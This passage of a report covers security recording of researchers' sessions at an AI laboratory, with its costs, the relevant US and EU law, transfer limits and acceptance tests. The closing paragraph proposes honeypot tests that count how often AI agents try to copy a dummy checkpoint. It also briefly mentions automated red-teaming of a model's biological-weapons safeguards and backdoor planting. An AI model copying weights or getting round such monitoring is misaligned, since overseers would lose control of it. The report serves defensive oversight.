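Suppose ten of the example laboratory's researchers do this work, and the detection software flags 20 per cent of their sessions instead of the usual 1 per cent. The ten would cause 1,000 false alerts a year, slightly more than the other 190 researchers together (950). Each would have about two alerts a week, while a colleague on another team would have one every two or three months. If each alert took 15 minutes to explain, a safety researcher would spend 25 hours a year explaining them.

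She could reduce that by running milder tests, which would defeat the purpose of the team. A laboratory could look for this by tracking the number and severity of dangerous-behaviour tests run on each new model. The reviewers might instead begin to dismiss every alert from the safety team. A theft through a safety researcher's account would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

The laboratory can avoid much of this by judging her sessions against her approved project and her own past work. Software that scans for alarming text could ignore prompts in an approved test. The alert for large outgoing transfers should still apply to her in full, since testing a model's refusals gives her no extra reason to send a checkpoint outside the laboratory.

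Exposure is also more dangerous for safety researchers, because their prompts, copied without context, could make a careful scientist look like someone planning a poisoning. The data that Meta exposed included full AI prompts.

Safety researchers may also need to report their own employer. Reuters reported that in 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI. The people who described the memo to Reuters did so anonymously, although Aschenbrenner had put his name to it.

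Session records would make whistleblowers easier to identify. Suppose an anonymous complaint to a regulator mentions a test result that only four of the 200 researchers had opened. A search of the storage log would narrow the suspects to those four. The security team has a legitimate reason to run the same search when someone leaks trade secrets, and the log can't show whether a researcher leaked secrets or complained to a regulator. Whatever the law says about whistleblowers, a researcher who knows that the search is possible may decide not to complain, or not to open the result at all.

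A laboratory could require someone outside management, such as an independent board member, to approve any search for the source of a disclosure. It could also let the safety team's representative see a log of those searches. Neither measure would reassure a researcher who distrusts the whole company, and the value of both would depend on someone refusing a search.

### What researchers could gain

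Recording can also help the people it covers. Supporters can make three claims for it, and a laboratory can check each of them.

Records can clear innocent researchers. If a stolen copy of the newest checkpoint turned up online and 12 researchers had opened that version in the relevant week, all 12 would be suspects. Transfer logs showing that 11 of them had sent out only a few megabytes would clear those 11 of having sent the copy themselves, without any need for video or a record of their code. Fuller recordings would help more if someone had leaked a table of settings, because they could show who never displayed it.

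Researchers can also come under suspicion because of the same records. The example laboratory's 1,000 false alerts average five per researcher each year, far more than the number of times anyone is likely to need the records to clear her. Recording benefits an innocent researcher on balance only if reviewers close most alerts from the logs without contacting her. She also needs the right to have investigators look for evidence in her favour, and she needs to ask before the laboratory deletes its videos after 90 days.

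A more everyday benefit of recording is that it preserves experiments. In the study by Titov and colleagues, saved notebooks would have omitted 71 per cent of the runs. A code log would keep all of them, so a researcher could recover the cell that produced a good plot three weeks ago. A safety researcher could use the log to prove that a model behaved dangerously on a certain date, even if somebody later deleted her notebook. But researchers benefit only if they can read their own logs, and many security teams would by default give access only to reviewers. Letting each researcher search her own sessions reveals nothing new to her, though anyone who stole her account could search them too. The laboratory can then count how often researchers search their logs, and if almost none do, it should stop presenting the recordings as a research tool.

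The strongest argument for recording is that it makes live access possible. Without it, a cautious laboratory might restrict researchers to a few approved functions or send them to a sealed room. Suppose that without recording, a laboratory would give live access to only 50 of its 200 researchers, and the other 150 would each lose 20 per cent of their output, equivalent to the work of 30 people. If recording reduced the output of all 200 by 5 per cent, the loss would be equivalent to the work of ten people, so the staff as a whole would produce more with recording.

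These figures are invented too. The argument fails if the laboratory would have granted the access anyway, which researchers can judge by watching the access list. If the list grows from 50 names to 200 when recording begins, they have received something in return for being recorded. If it stays at 50, or everyone on it already had unrecorded access, the laboratory has only added a burden.

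## Legal limits on recording staff

A laboratory that offers live access in return for recording must follow wiretap, privacy and labour laws, which depend mainly on where the researcher works. In the United States, an employer that gives notice and gets consent can record most of what happens on its own systems. In Europe, it must also show that it needs the recording and that a less intrusive method would not be enough. The rules below are general information, not legal advice. They grew out of disputes about telephones, e-mail and office computers, so how they apply to notebook sessions is partly guesswork.

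### Federal wiretap law

US federal law makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) sets the penalty at a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* puts the maximum fine for an organisation at $500,000. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines intercepting as acquiring a communication's contents with a device, and an electronic communication as almost any transfer of writing or data through a system that affects interstate commerce. A proxy that logs notebook cells in transit could well count as intercepting them.

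The simplest solution is to get the researcher's consent. Under federal law, an interception is lawful if one party consents beforehand, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If the researcher signs a consent form before her first session, that law lets the laboratory record her messages and those a colleague sends her.

An employer without consent would have to rely on narrower exceptions. One covers equipment used in the ordinary course of business, but its wording refers to telephones and telegraphs, not notebook servers. In *Lourdes Rachel Arias and Louis J. Albero v. Mutual Central Alarm Service*, an alarm company that recorded its calls with a machine attached to the telephone system won in the district court on this ground. The Department of Justice's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"* notes that appeal courts disagree about the exception even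 for telephone extensions. Another exception lets a provider of a communication service intercept messages when necessary to protect its rights or property. A laboratory that runs its own notebook servers could argue that it is such a provider and that the weights are its property, but getting signed consent is much safer.

Some courts have ruled that the wiretap law does not cover keystroke loggers. In 2004, a federal judge dismissed an indictment over a device that recorded keystrokes on their way from a keyboard to the computer. The *Order re: Motion to Dismiss* accepts that the device intercepted a signal, but holds that the signal does not travel on a system that affects interstate commerce. CYB3RCRIM3's *Keylogging, Wiretapping and Employers* (2011) describes a judge applying similar reasoning to an employer's keylogger in *Rene v. G.F. Fishers*. Another court declined to decide the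 point before seeing more evidence, according to *Toward a Cohesive Interpretation of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, an older law article. This reasoning applies less well to notebooks, because a cell has to cross a network to reach the kernel.

According to the same article, the federal law does not cover silent video. Silent video might include a screen recording without sound, although the rule comes from a case about cameras.

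It can be illegal to use what a recorder captures, even if the recording itself was legal. In *Rene*, an employer used its keylogger to get into an employee's personal e-mail. *Keyloggers Beware* (Gavejian, 2011) explains that the court held this may have violated a separate law on stored messages. A reviewer who finds a researcher's personal password in a recording should never try the password.

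### New York and California

The New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) requires private employers that monitor telephone, e-mail or internet use to notify each affected employee in writing on hiring. The employee must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where staff can easily see it. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. If each of the example laboratory's 200 researchers counted as a separate offence, the maximum total would be $595,500, though the statute doesn't specify how to count offences.

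New York exempts processes that manage the volume of e-mail or internet use, target no particular individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. An alert on the laboratory's total outgoing traffic might qualify, but a running total for each researcher probably would not, because it is meant to single out individuals. Delaware, New Jersey, Maine and Connecticut also have electronic monitoring laws, according to the National Law Review's *California's New Workplace Surveillance Law*.

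California's Penal Code requires everyone's consent before someone records a confidential conversation, so an employer needs all the participants' agreement if its session recorder picks up the sound of a video call. The state's consumer privacy law also covers employees of large businesses. These employers must tell staff, at or before collection, what kinds of personal data they collect, why, and how long they keep it.

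Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will ban AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state, so a laboratory in California could not buy insider-threat software that rates how resentful or stressed its researchers are. Lawyers' summaries differ on whether employees can sue. The National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) reports that they can't sue under the law directly, though they may be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf. The National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill* (2026) lists a private right of action.

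SB 947 matters more for session review (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If that person can't, the employer may not use the result. The employer must give the employee written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

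The definition includes software that produces a score or classification to assist human decisions that materially affect people. It excludes firewalls, antivirus software and tools that manage access. A rule that blocks transfers to unapproved addresses seems to count as a firewall. An AI reviewer that scores a researcher's sessions probably falls under the law once a manager uses the score to suspend her. In a lawsuit, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The example laboratory would need a human to check alerts even without the law, because so few of them are genuine.

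SB 947 also exempts systems that an employer reasonably needs to fulfil a federal national-security contract. A laboratory with one defence contract could use this exemption only for the work that contract covers.

### Petitions and unions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the US when they act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The petition at Meta against keystroke tracking is a typical example. An employer may not spy on such activity or give staff the impression that it does. The Act does not protect supervisors, which could exclude some research leads.

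The National Labor Relations Act doesn't prohibit ordinary security logging, even when the logs happen to catch two researchers discussing a petition in a notebook comment. An employer risks violating the Act if somebody searches the logs for the word "petition". In 2022, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed treating many kinds of intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful. Her successor withdrew the proposal in 2025, but the Act has not changed.

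### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for recording staff and may collect only the data its purpose requires. A signed consent form carries much less legal weight than in the US, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Most laboratories would instead have to rely on their legitimate interest in protecting the model weights, and balance that interest against the researchers' privacy. They would normally also have to complete a written impact assessment before starting such extensive monitoring.

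In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer dismissed for sending personal messages from a work account. His employer had recorded his chats for about a week and produced a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his fiancée and his brother. He knew that the employer banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages. The European court found, by 11 votes to 6, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It said national courts should ask whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how much it captured, why it needed the contents, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what it did with the results.

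The question about contents also gives a laboratory a legal reason to log everyone's transfers but open the code log only when it needs to.

Germany's Federal Labour Court set a stricter limit the same year. An employer had announced that it would log its staff's computer use, then installed software that recorded a web developer's keystrokes and took regular screenshots. The developer admitted doing some private work on the computer, and the employer dismissed him. The court refused to consider the recordings and ruled the dismissal invalid, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it started recording. The developer's failure to object to the announcement did not count as consent.

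Continuous keystroke recording at a German office of the example laboratory would conflict with this ruling. Logging only executed cells, and only on servers that can open a protected checkpoint, should be easier to defend because it captures work and leaves out private typing. The ruling doesn't settle whether those limits are enough to make the logging lawful.

German staff can also elect a works council. Where one exists, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, even if monitoring is not the purpose. A conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. French employers have to inform and consult their staff committee first. A laboratory should allow months for these steps, and should expect a works council to bargain over who sees the recordings and how long they are kept.

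On 19 December 2024, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 over software that recorded periods of inactivity and regularly took screenshots of home workers' computers (Botchorichvili, *France: Company fined for monitoring remote workers*). The company breached GDPR articles on excessive data, legal basis, information for staff, security and impact assessments (GDPR Enforcement Tracker, 2025). It used the software from September 2021 to October 2022 (Arthur Cox, *Employee Monitoring at Work*, 2025). The company said that its measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally (HR Policy Global, *GDPR*).

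The case doesn't make a laboratory's screen video illegal, because protecting a model worth billions is a much stronger reason for screenshots than checking whether people are at their desks. But a laboratory would struggle to justify recording a researcher's screen while they answer e-mail with no checkpoint open.

The larger fine, €32 million, went to Amazon's French warehouse business. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) calls the company's system for tracking activity and performance excessively intrusive. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that CNIL also considered it excessive to keep all the data on every worker for 31 days. Amazon disagreed with the fine and reserved the right to appeal. The example laboratory plans to keep its video and code for much longer. It could argue that investigations often start months after a theft, as Google's did, whereas warehouse managers have little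 use for month-old scanner data. It would need to make that argument separately for each type of record.

The UK has kept a version of the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025), the UK regulator's October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers covers screen captures and audio and video recording, and stresses that monitoring must be necessary, proportionate and transparent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed parts of UK data protection law, including the rules on automated decisions, so a laboratory in London should read the guidance alongside the Act.

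### AI reviewers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about dismissing them. An AI system that reads researchers' sessions and flags suspicious ones probably fits this description.

A laboratory could object that the system protects files and doesn't evaluate employees. It could also argue that sorting sessions for a human reviewer falls under the Act's exemption for some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. But that exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and comparing a researcher's session with her own past behaviour to decide how suspicious she is looks very much like profiling. The laboratory's case is stronger for a fixed alert on 100 gigabytes of outgoing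 data, which may not be AI, and for software that reviews only AI agents, which are not workers.

Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. From then, an employer using such a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. A laboratory that built its own reviewer would also have the developer's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data has applied since February 2025.

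### Searches for a whistleblower

California's SB 53 gives laboratories a reason to record sessions and limits what they can do with the recordings. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", and session logs are an obvious part of such security.

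The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a chapter to the state's Labor Code that protects whistleblowers. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

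At the example laboratory, the ten safety researchers would probably qualify and most of the other 190 would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects those 190 if they report suspected lawbreaking, but not necessarily if they report a danger that breaks no law.

US federal law protects whistleblowers only in some circumstances. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Other statutes protect people who report securities fraud. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers was introduced in the Senate in 2025 but does not appear to have become law. In the EU, a 2019 directive bans retaliation against whistleblowers and requires companies to keep confidential the identity of anyone who uses their reporting channels.

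None of these laws forbids every search of session records after a leak, but a search can itself be misconduct. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of the bank Barclays, about £642,000 for trying, unsuccessfully, to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The fine depended on banking rules that don't apply to AI laboratories, but managers there could easily make the same mistake, and session records would give them a much better search tool.

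A search also creates evidence. If a manager searched on Monday for everyone who had opened a certain test result and dismissed one of them on Friday, the log of that search would help her lawyer prove retaliation. SB 947 also bars employers from using an automated system to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them.

The safest approach is to limit searches to the security problem and avoid trying to identify the source. If weights appear online, investigators can look for large transfers without asking who has complained to a regulator. The laboratory has little security reason to search at all when a regulator asks about a test result, because no weights are missing. When a leak might be both a theft and a protected report, a lawyer who does not answer to the criticised managers should approve the search terms in writing beforehand.

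### What a notice should contain

A vague notice that the company "may monitor its systems" might satisfy New York law, but it would be a poor defence after *Bărbulescu*. The example laboratory could use a notice like the following, adapted for each office.

| Term | What the laboratory might tell researchers |
|---|---|
| What it captures | Logins, checkpoint reads, transfers, the code and output of each cell, and screen video while a protected checkpoint is open |
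| Why | To detect and investigate theft or misuse of models, and never to assess performance or train AI |
| Who may view it | Reviewers, for sessions assigned to them; video only with the approval of the head of security and a lawyer; line managers never |
| For how long | Video for 90 days, code and output for 1 year, and access and transfer records for 3 years, unless an investigation puts a hold on them |
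| On what grounds | An alert, a random sample, a departure or a written investigation request, and never to identify the source of a protected report |
| How AI is involved | An AI system reads sessions first, and a person makes every decision about a researcher |
| How to answer an accusation | See the evidence, reply before any decision, ask for other records, and appeal to someone outside the security team |

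The laboratory should add the legal basis and contact details that the GDPR requires, and tell researchers in Europe that they can ask for a copy of their own data.

The right to answer needs a deadline and a way to preserve evidence. If an alert concerns a session from 80 days ago, and the video that might clear the researcher will be deleted in ten days, the laboratory should preserve it when it opens the case, before it contacts her. It could then give her ten working days to reply, with a colleague or lawyer present if she wants one. She may need to see only a few cells and a transfer record. The laboratory can redact another team's secrets from these, but it should not discipline her on evidence she has had no chance to explain.

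## Choosing which sessions to record and testing the setup

European law requires a laboratory to show that recording is necessary, which is much easier for its newest checkpoint than for a model anyone can download. The laboratory should therefore choose a level of access for each model, then test whether the records it relies on are actually created.

### Choosing a level for each model

A laboratory can leave access unrecorded, keep audit logs only, record sessions in full, record them with a second person present, or end live access and have researchers submit jobs for approval. The security team could choose by asking these questions in order, starting again whenever a new model arrives:

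1. Would a thief gain anything? If the model is weaker than one that anyone can download, and contains no secret methods, leave access unrecorded.
2. Would theft do serious harm? If not, keep audit logs only.
3. Does the work need live access? If not, have researchers submit jobs.
4. Can large amounts of data leave the servers? If so, limit outgoing transfers before opening the model to live work.
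5. How many people need live access? Record them all in full, and if there are too many to review, move some of them to submitted jobs.
6. Will the session change or move the stored checkpoint? If so, add a second person.

Two published schemes support parts of this procedure. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for the highest security level assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Monitoring increases from periodic account checks at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of restricted-system use at the highest.

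*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access by what it lets someone do. It rates reading a model's internals as a high theft risk. It rates changing them as the riskiest access overall, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. The ratings are indicative and concern outside evaluators, but an employee with the same access could do the same damage.

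Having a second person present for 10,000 three-hour sessions a year would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time staff, while covering 50 sessions a year that alter or move a stored checkpoint would take 150 hours. Unlike a recording, a colleague who understands the work can object before the researcher runs a command. The draft standard also requires two authorised people in the most protected rooms at all times, and the NIST guidance it builds on suggests rotating the people who share authority to make collusion less likely.

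### Live work or submitted jobs

A draft by Thiergart and colleagues would end notebook sessions on the most sensitive models by banning interactive coding in the isolated areas that hold the weights, even for interpretability research. Staff would have to test and cryptographically sign all code before it ran there. Researchers could still quickly try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments without direct access to those weights. The draft is meant to prepare laboratories for 2028 or 2029 and doesn't describe current practice.

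If a job imports a file such as layer_tools.py and the signature covers that file, the version that runs is the version someone reviewed, which a notebook log doesn't ensure. But a thousand separately approved jobs that each send out 1 gigabyte could together send out half of the 2-terabyte checkpoint, so the approver also needs a running total of the data each person's jobs have sent out. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI chips, which lack protection against someone combining individually authorised operations to extract data.

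The time spent on approvals depends on how often researchers change their minds. Suppose the debugging session at the start of this report took 60 runs. If each run needed a ten-minute approval, the researcher would wait ten hours. If she could group the runs into eight jobs, she would wait 80 minutes. Even with that grouping, 20 researchers with two such sessions a day would need about 53 hours of approvals a day, the work of seven or eight full-time reviewers.

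Submitted jobs suit repetitive work much better than live sessions do. Quantising a checkpoint needs the same code each time, so a reviewer can approve a template once and let software check that each job uses that template and an approved destination. A laboratory could therefore keep live access for finding unfamiliar faults and use jobs for standard tests and conversions.

Isolation may become more practical as laboratories gain experience. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype high-security environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it gave no figure for that loss. It also planned to put inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments soon. Inference is more predictable than debugging, so this plan doesn't show that researchers could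 manage without live access.

### What recording adds when transfers are blocked

Suppose someone starts copying the 2-terabyte checkpoint out of the laboratory at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy finishes at about 1:27 p.m. A reviewer who opens the recording the following Monday is more than six days too late to stop it, and the same connection could have carried 37 complete copies by then. The copy would still be running after a week only if it transferred at less than about 3.3 megabytes per second.

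If outgoing transfers are unrestricted, recording deters some people from taking the model weights but does little else to stop them. It mainly helps the laboratory find out afterwards who took the weights and which version they took.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on data leaving the areas that hold the weights, set low enough to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. The example laboratory does not meet this condition if all 200 researchers use the newest checkpoint, because their activation files total 6.4 terabytes a year. If only 20 use it, they need to take out about 2.6 gigabytes per working day.

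A limit of 4 gigabytes a day would leave researchers some room. Copying out the full checkpoint would then take 500 days, and copying out a version quantised to 4 bits would take 125. At most 28 gigabytes, or 1.4 per cent of the checkpoint, could leave between weekly reviews. Researchers who need hundreds of gigabytes of activations would have to analyse them inside the protected environment, as the draft standard recommends for work with high data volumes.

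Once such a limit is in place, recordings can still show an attempted transfer that the limit cut short, so investigators can act while the thief has very little. They also hold evidence of actions the limit can't stop, such as altering the model, reading a table of training settings or taking a steering vector. If the laboratory can adopt only one of the two measures, it should limit transfers.

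### The example laboratory's choice

The laboratory could apply the procedure like this:

| Model and task | Harm if stolen | Live work needed | Users | Outgoing transfers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a public model | None | Often | 200 | Open | Unrecorded |
| Older in-house models | Moderate | Often | 200 | Automatic pause at 100 GB per person | Audit logs only |
| Newest checkpoint: debugging and interpretability | Severe | Yes | 20 | 4 GB a day in total | Full recording |
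| Newest checkpoint: changing or moving the stored copy | Severe | Sometimes | A few of the 20 | 4 GB a day in total | Recording with a second person |
| Newest checkpoint: standard tests and quantising | Severe | No | 180 | 4 GB a day in total | Approved jobs |

The 20 researchers hold a tenth of all sessions. Recording only theirs in full reduces the work by the same proportion:

| | All 200 researchers | Only the 20 |
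|---|---|---|
| Sessions recorded a year | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours recorded a year | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Video a year | 67.5 TB | 6.75 TB |
| Hours to watch everything at four times speed | 75,000 | 7,500 |
| False alerts a year, at 1 per cent of sessions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hours to check those alerts | 333 | 33 |
| Precision, if a recorded session contains the year's one theft | 0.09% | 0.9% |

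The higher precision depends on thieves preferring the newest checkpoint. If theft were equally likely in every session, the 10,000 recorded sessions would contain one theft every ten years, and precision would stay at 0.09 per cent. The other nine thefts would happen in sessions with only audit logs. The transfer alert would still cover those sessions, but investigators would have no record of the code.

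The laboratory can use some of the time it saves to review a larger share of the recorded sessions. The 750 hours needed to review a random 1 per cent of all sessions would cover 10 per cent of the recorded ones. Someone with ten bad sessions would then have a 65 per cent chance of having at least one of them reviewed, instead of 10 per cent.

Recording only 20 of the 200 researchers would mainly help the other 180, since each of the 20 would still face about five false alerts a year. If recording reduced a researcher's output by 5 per cent, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of one person's work instead of ten people's.

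The shorter access list itself also cuts the chance of at least one leak from 98 per cent to 33 per cent, using Nevo's illustrative risk of 2 per cent per person. The laboratory should repeat the procedure when a newer checkpoint replaces this one, or the group under full recording will grow with every release.

### Four acceptance tests

Before opening the newest checkpoint, the laboratory should test the whole system. NIST's controls call for tests of whether data can leave, and for developers to test their systems. NIST lets each organisation set the frequency, depth (how rigorous the tests are) and coverage (how many parts they include), so the pass marks here are only suggestions.

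The first test uses a script with a known result. A tester logs in, opens a dummy checkpoint, runs some cells, imports a file, starts another program, has an AI agent run a cell and submits an overnight job. A second person then checks the records against a list of expected entries. If all of 300 scripted actions appear, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that it is losing fewer than about 1 in 100 of them. For checkpoint reads, recording all of 3,000 test reads would lower that limit to about 1 in 1,000. The test should also run when the servers are busy, because some loggers lose events under load.

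Next, the tester stops one logging component at a time, such as the notebook proxy, the screen recorder or the storage log. Each time, access should stop too, including for any notebook kernel that keeps running after the browser disconnects. The tester checks this by leaving a harmless loop running and seeing whether it can still read files or send data. Researchers run a cell about every 40 seconds, so if access stops within ten seconds, usually no more than one cell will go unrecorded.

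For the third test, the laboratory makes a dummy checkpoint from random numbers, with the same size and format as the real one, and registers its hash as protected. The tester then tries to send it to a laboratory-owned machine outside the protected environment. If the controls fail, nothing valuable leaves the environment. The tester should repeat the test with a smaller converted copy, whose hash won't match. The tester should also check that each person's running total carries over to the next day.

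Finally, an investigator who knows nothing about a test session reconstructs it from the records alone by answering the six questions, from who acted to whether the records can be trusted. The tester then compares the answers with a private account of what happened. Some test sessions should be odd but innocent, and "the records can't show this" should count as correct when it is true. Ten correct reconstructions out of ten would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 26 per cent, so the laboratory should keep adding new test sessions.

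| Test | Suggested pass mark | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Known script | Every expected record appears, with the right person or agent | Nightly, and after each software update |
| Stopped logger | Reads, transfers and new cells stop within 10 seconds, and staff get an alert | Monthly, outside working hours |
| Dummy checkpoint | At most 4 GB leaves the newest checkpoint's servers, or 100 GB the others | Monthly |
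| Reconstruction | All answers about the person, checkpoint and transfers are right, within one working day | Ten sessions a quarter |

Automation makes frequent testing practical. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people who had tried to defeat its biological-weapons safeguards for a reward. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. This result is Anthropic's own and concerns safeguards on a model's answers, so software may do less well at finding gaps in session records.

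Replaying an old incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, can also test detection software, but it can't reveal events that the recorder missed.

### Measures for everyday use

The laboratory needs a few figures to tell whether the system still works between tests. One is coverage, the share of sessions opening a protected model that have complete recordings. The laboratory should count these sessions from the storage log, because a session recorder can't count the ones it missed. If the log shows that 10,000 sessions opened the newest checkpoint and 9,990 of them have complete recordings, coverage is 99.9 per cent, and the laboratory should investigate the other ten.

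The slowest alerts matter more than the average time to alert. If 19 alerts reach a person in five minutes and one takes 63 hours over a weekend, the average is about 3.2 hours, which is far from any of the actual times. A reasonable target might be for every alert about a transfer to reach a person within 30 minutes, with an automatic pause in the meantime.

A recording should count as reviewed only if a person opened it. For the 20 researchers, the target could be to review every recording that triggered an alert and a random 10 per cent of the rest.

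The laboratory should also count the hours researchers lose to these controls. If each of the 20 researchers spends five minutes a day on access requests, that is 417 hours a year. Writing a purpose for every session adds 83 hours, and explaining 100 alerts at 15 minutes each adds 25. The total of 525 hours is about 1.5 per cent of their working time. If that share rose above 2 per cent, the laboratory could look for approvals to automate. The total excludes experiments that researchers never try because of the recording, so the laboratory should compare it with the earlier measures of exploratory work.

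### Limits on testing people

The acceptance tests check equipment and procedures. Kelly, the retired FBI agent, says such tests work well in airport screening. Staff occasionally send a forbidden object through security to see whether the screeners find it. This is easy to test because the target is "very specific and finite". A dummy model checkpoint is a similarly clear target.

It is much harder to test whether an employee is honest. Kelly says it would be highly unusual to run a sting on randomly chosen employees, such as having an actor offer researchers money for the weights. He says investigators would need reasonable suspicion first, because otherwise they might induce someone to do something that person would never have done alone. Stings are also expensive, and Kelly says he would be unhappy to be the target of one.

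Kelly was speaking mainly about the US government, whose employees have constitutional rights against it. A private laboratory faces different legal limits, but the practical objections still apply. If one of its 200 researchers were willing to sell the weights, testing everyone would mean offering bribes to the 199 others, and the willing one might well refuse. A quick offer from a stranger would be a poor imitation of real recruitment, which Kelly says takes skill and time. It would also be a poor imitation of a real sale, because insiders who sell secrets usually work hard to hide their identity, as his interviewer, Buck Shlegeris, points out.

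Phishing tests, in which an employer sends its staff a fake malicious e-mail, are more acceptable. Kelly says that they happen all the time, that he fell for one himself, and that he has never heard of anyone losing their job over one. Employers use the results for training. The laboratory could test its approvers similarly by occasionally sending them an access request with no proper reason and explaining the mistake to anyone who approves it.

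It could also add one invented theft a month to the reviewers' queue. With about 100 false alerts a year, about one case in nine would then be an invented theft, which may help because people often miss very rare targets. The reviewers should know that such cases exist, and nobody should lose their job for missing one. Kelly recommends keeping an insider-threat team slightly independent of the security department to avoid conflicts of interest. For the same reason, the internal auditors should run these tests instead of the security team.

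The laboratory can go much further with AI agents. Kelly points out that an AI model has no constitutional rights, and Shlegeris argues that even a very elaborate test can be worth running, because the same model does so much work. The laboratory could leave a dummy checkpoint within an agent's reach in thousands of test sessions and count how often the agent tries to copy it. If the agent tries even once, the laboratory could withdraw live access from every agent running on the same model until it finds out why.
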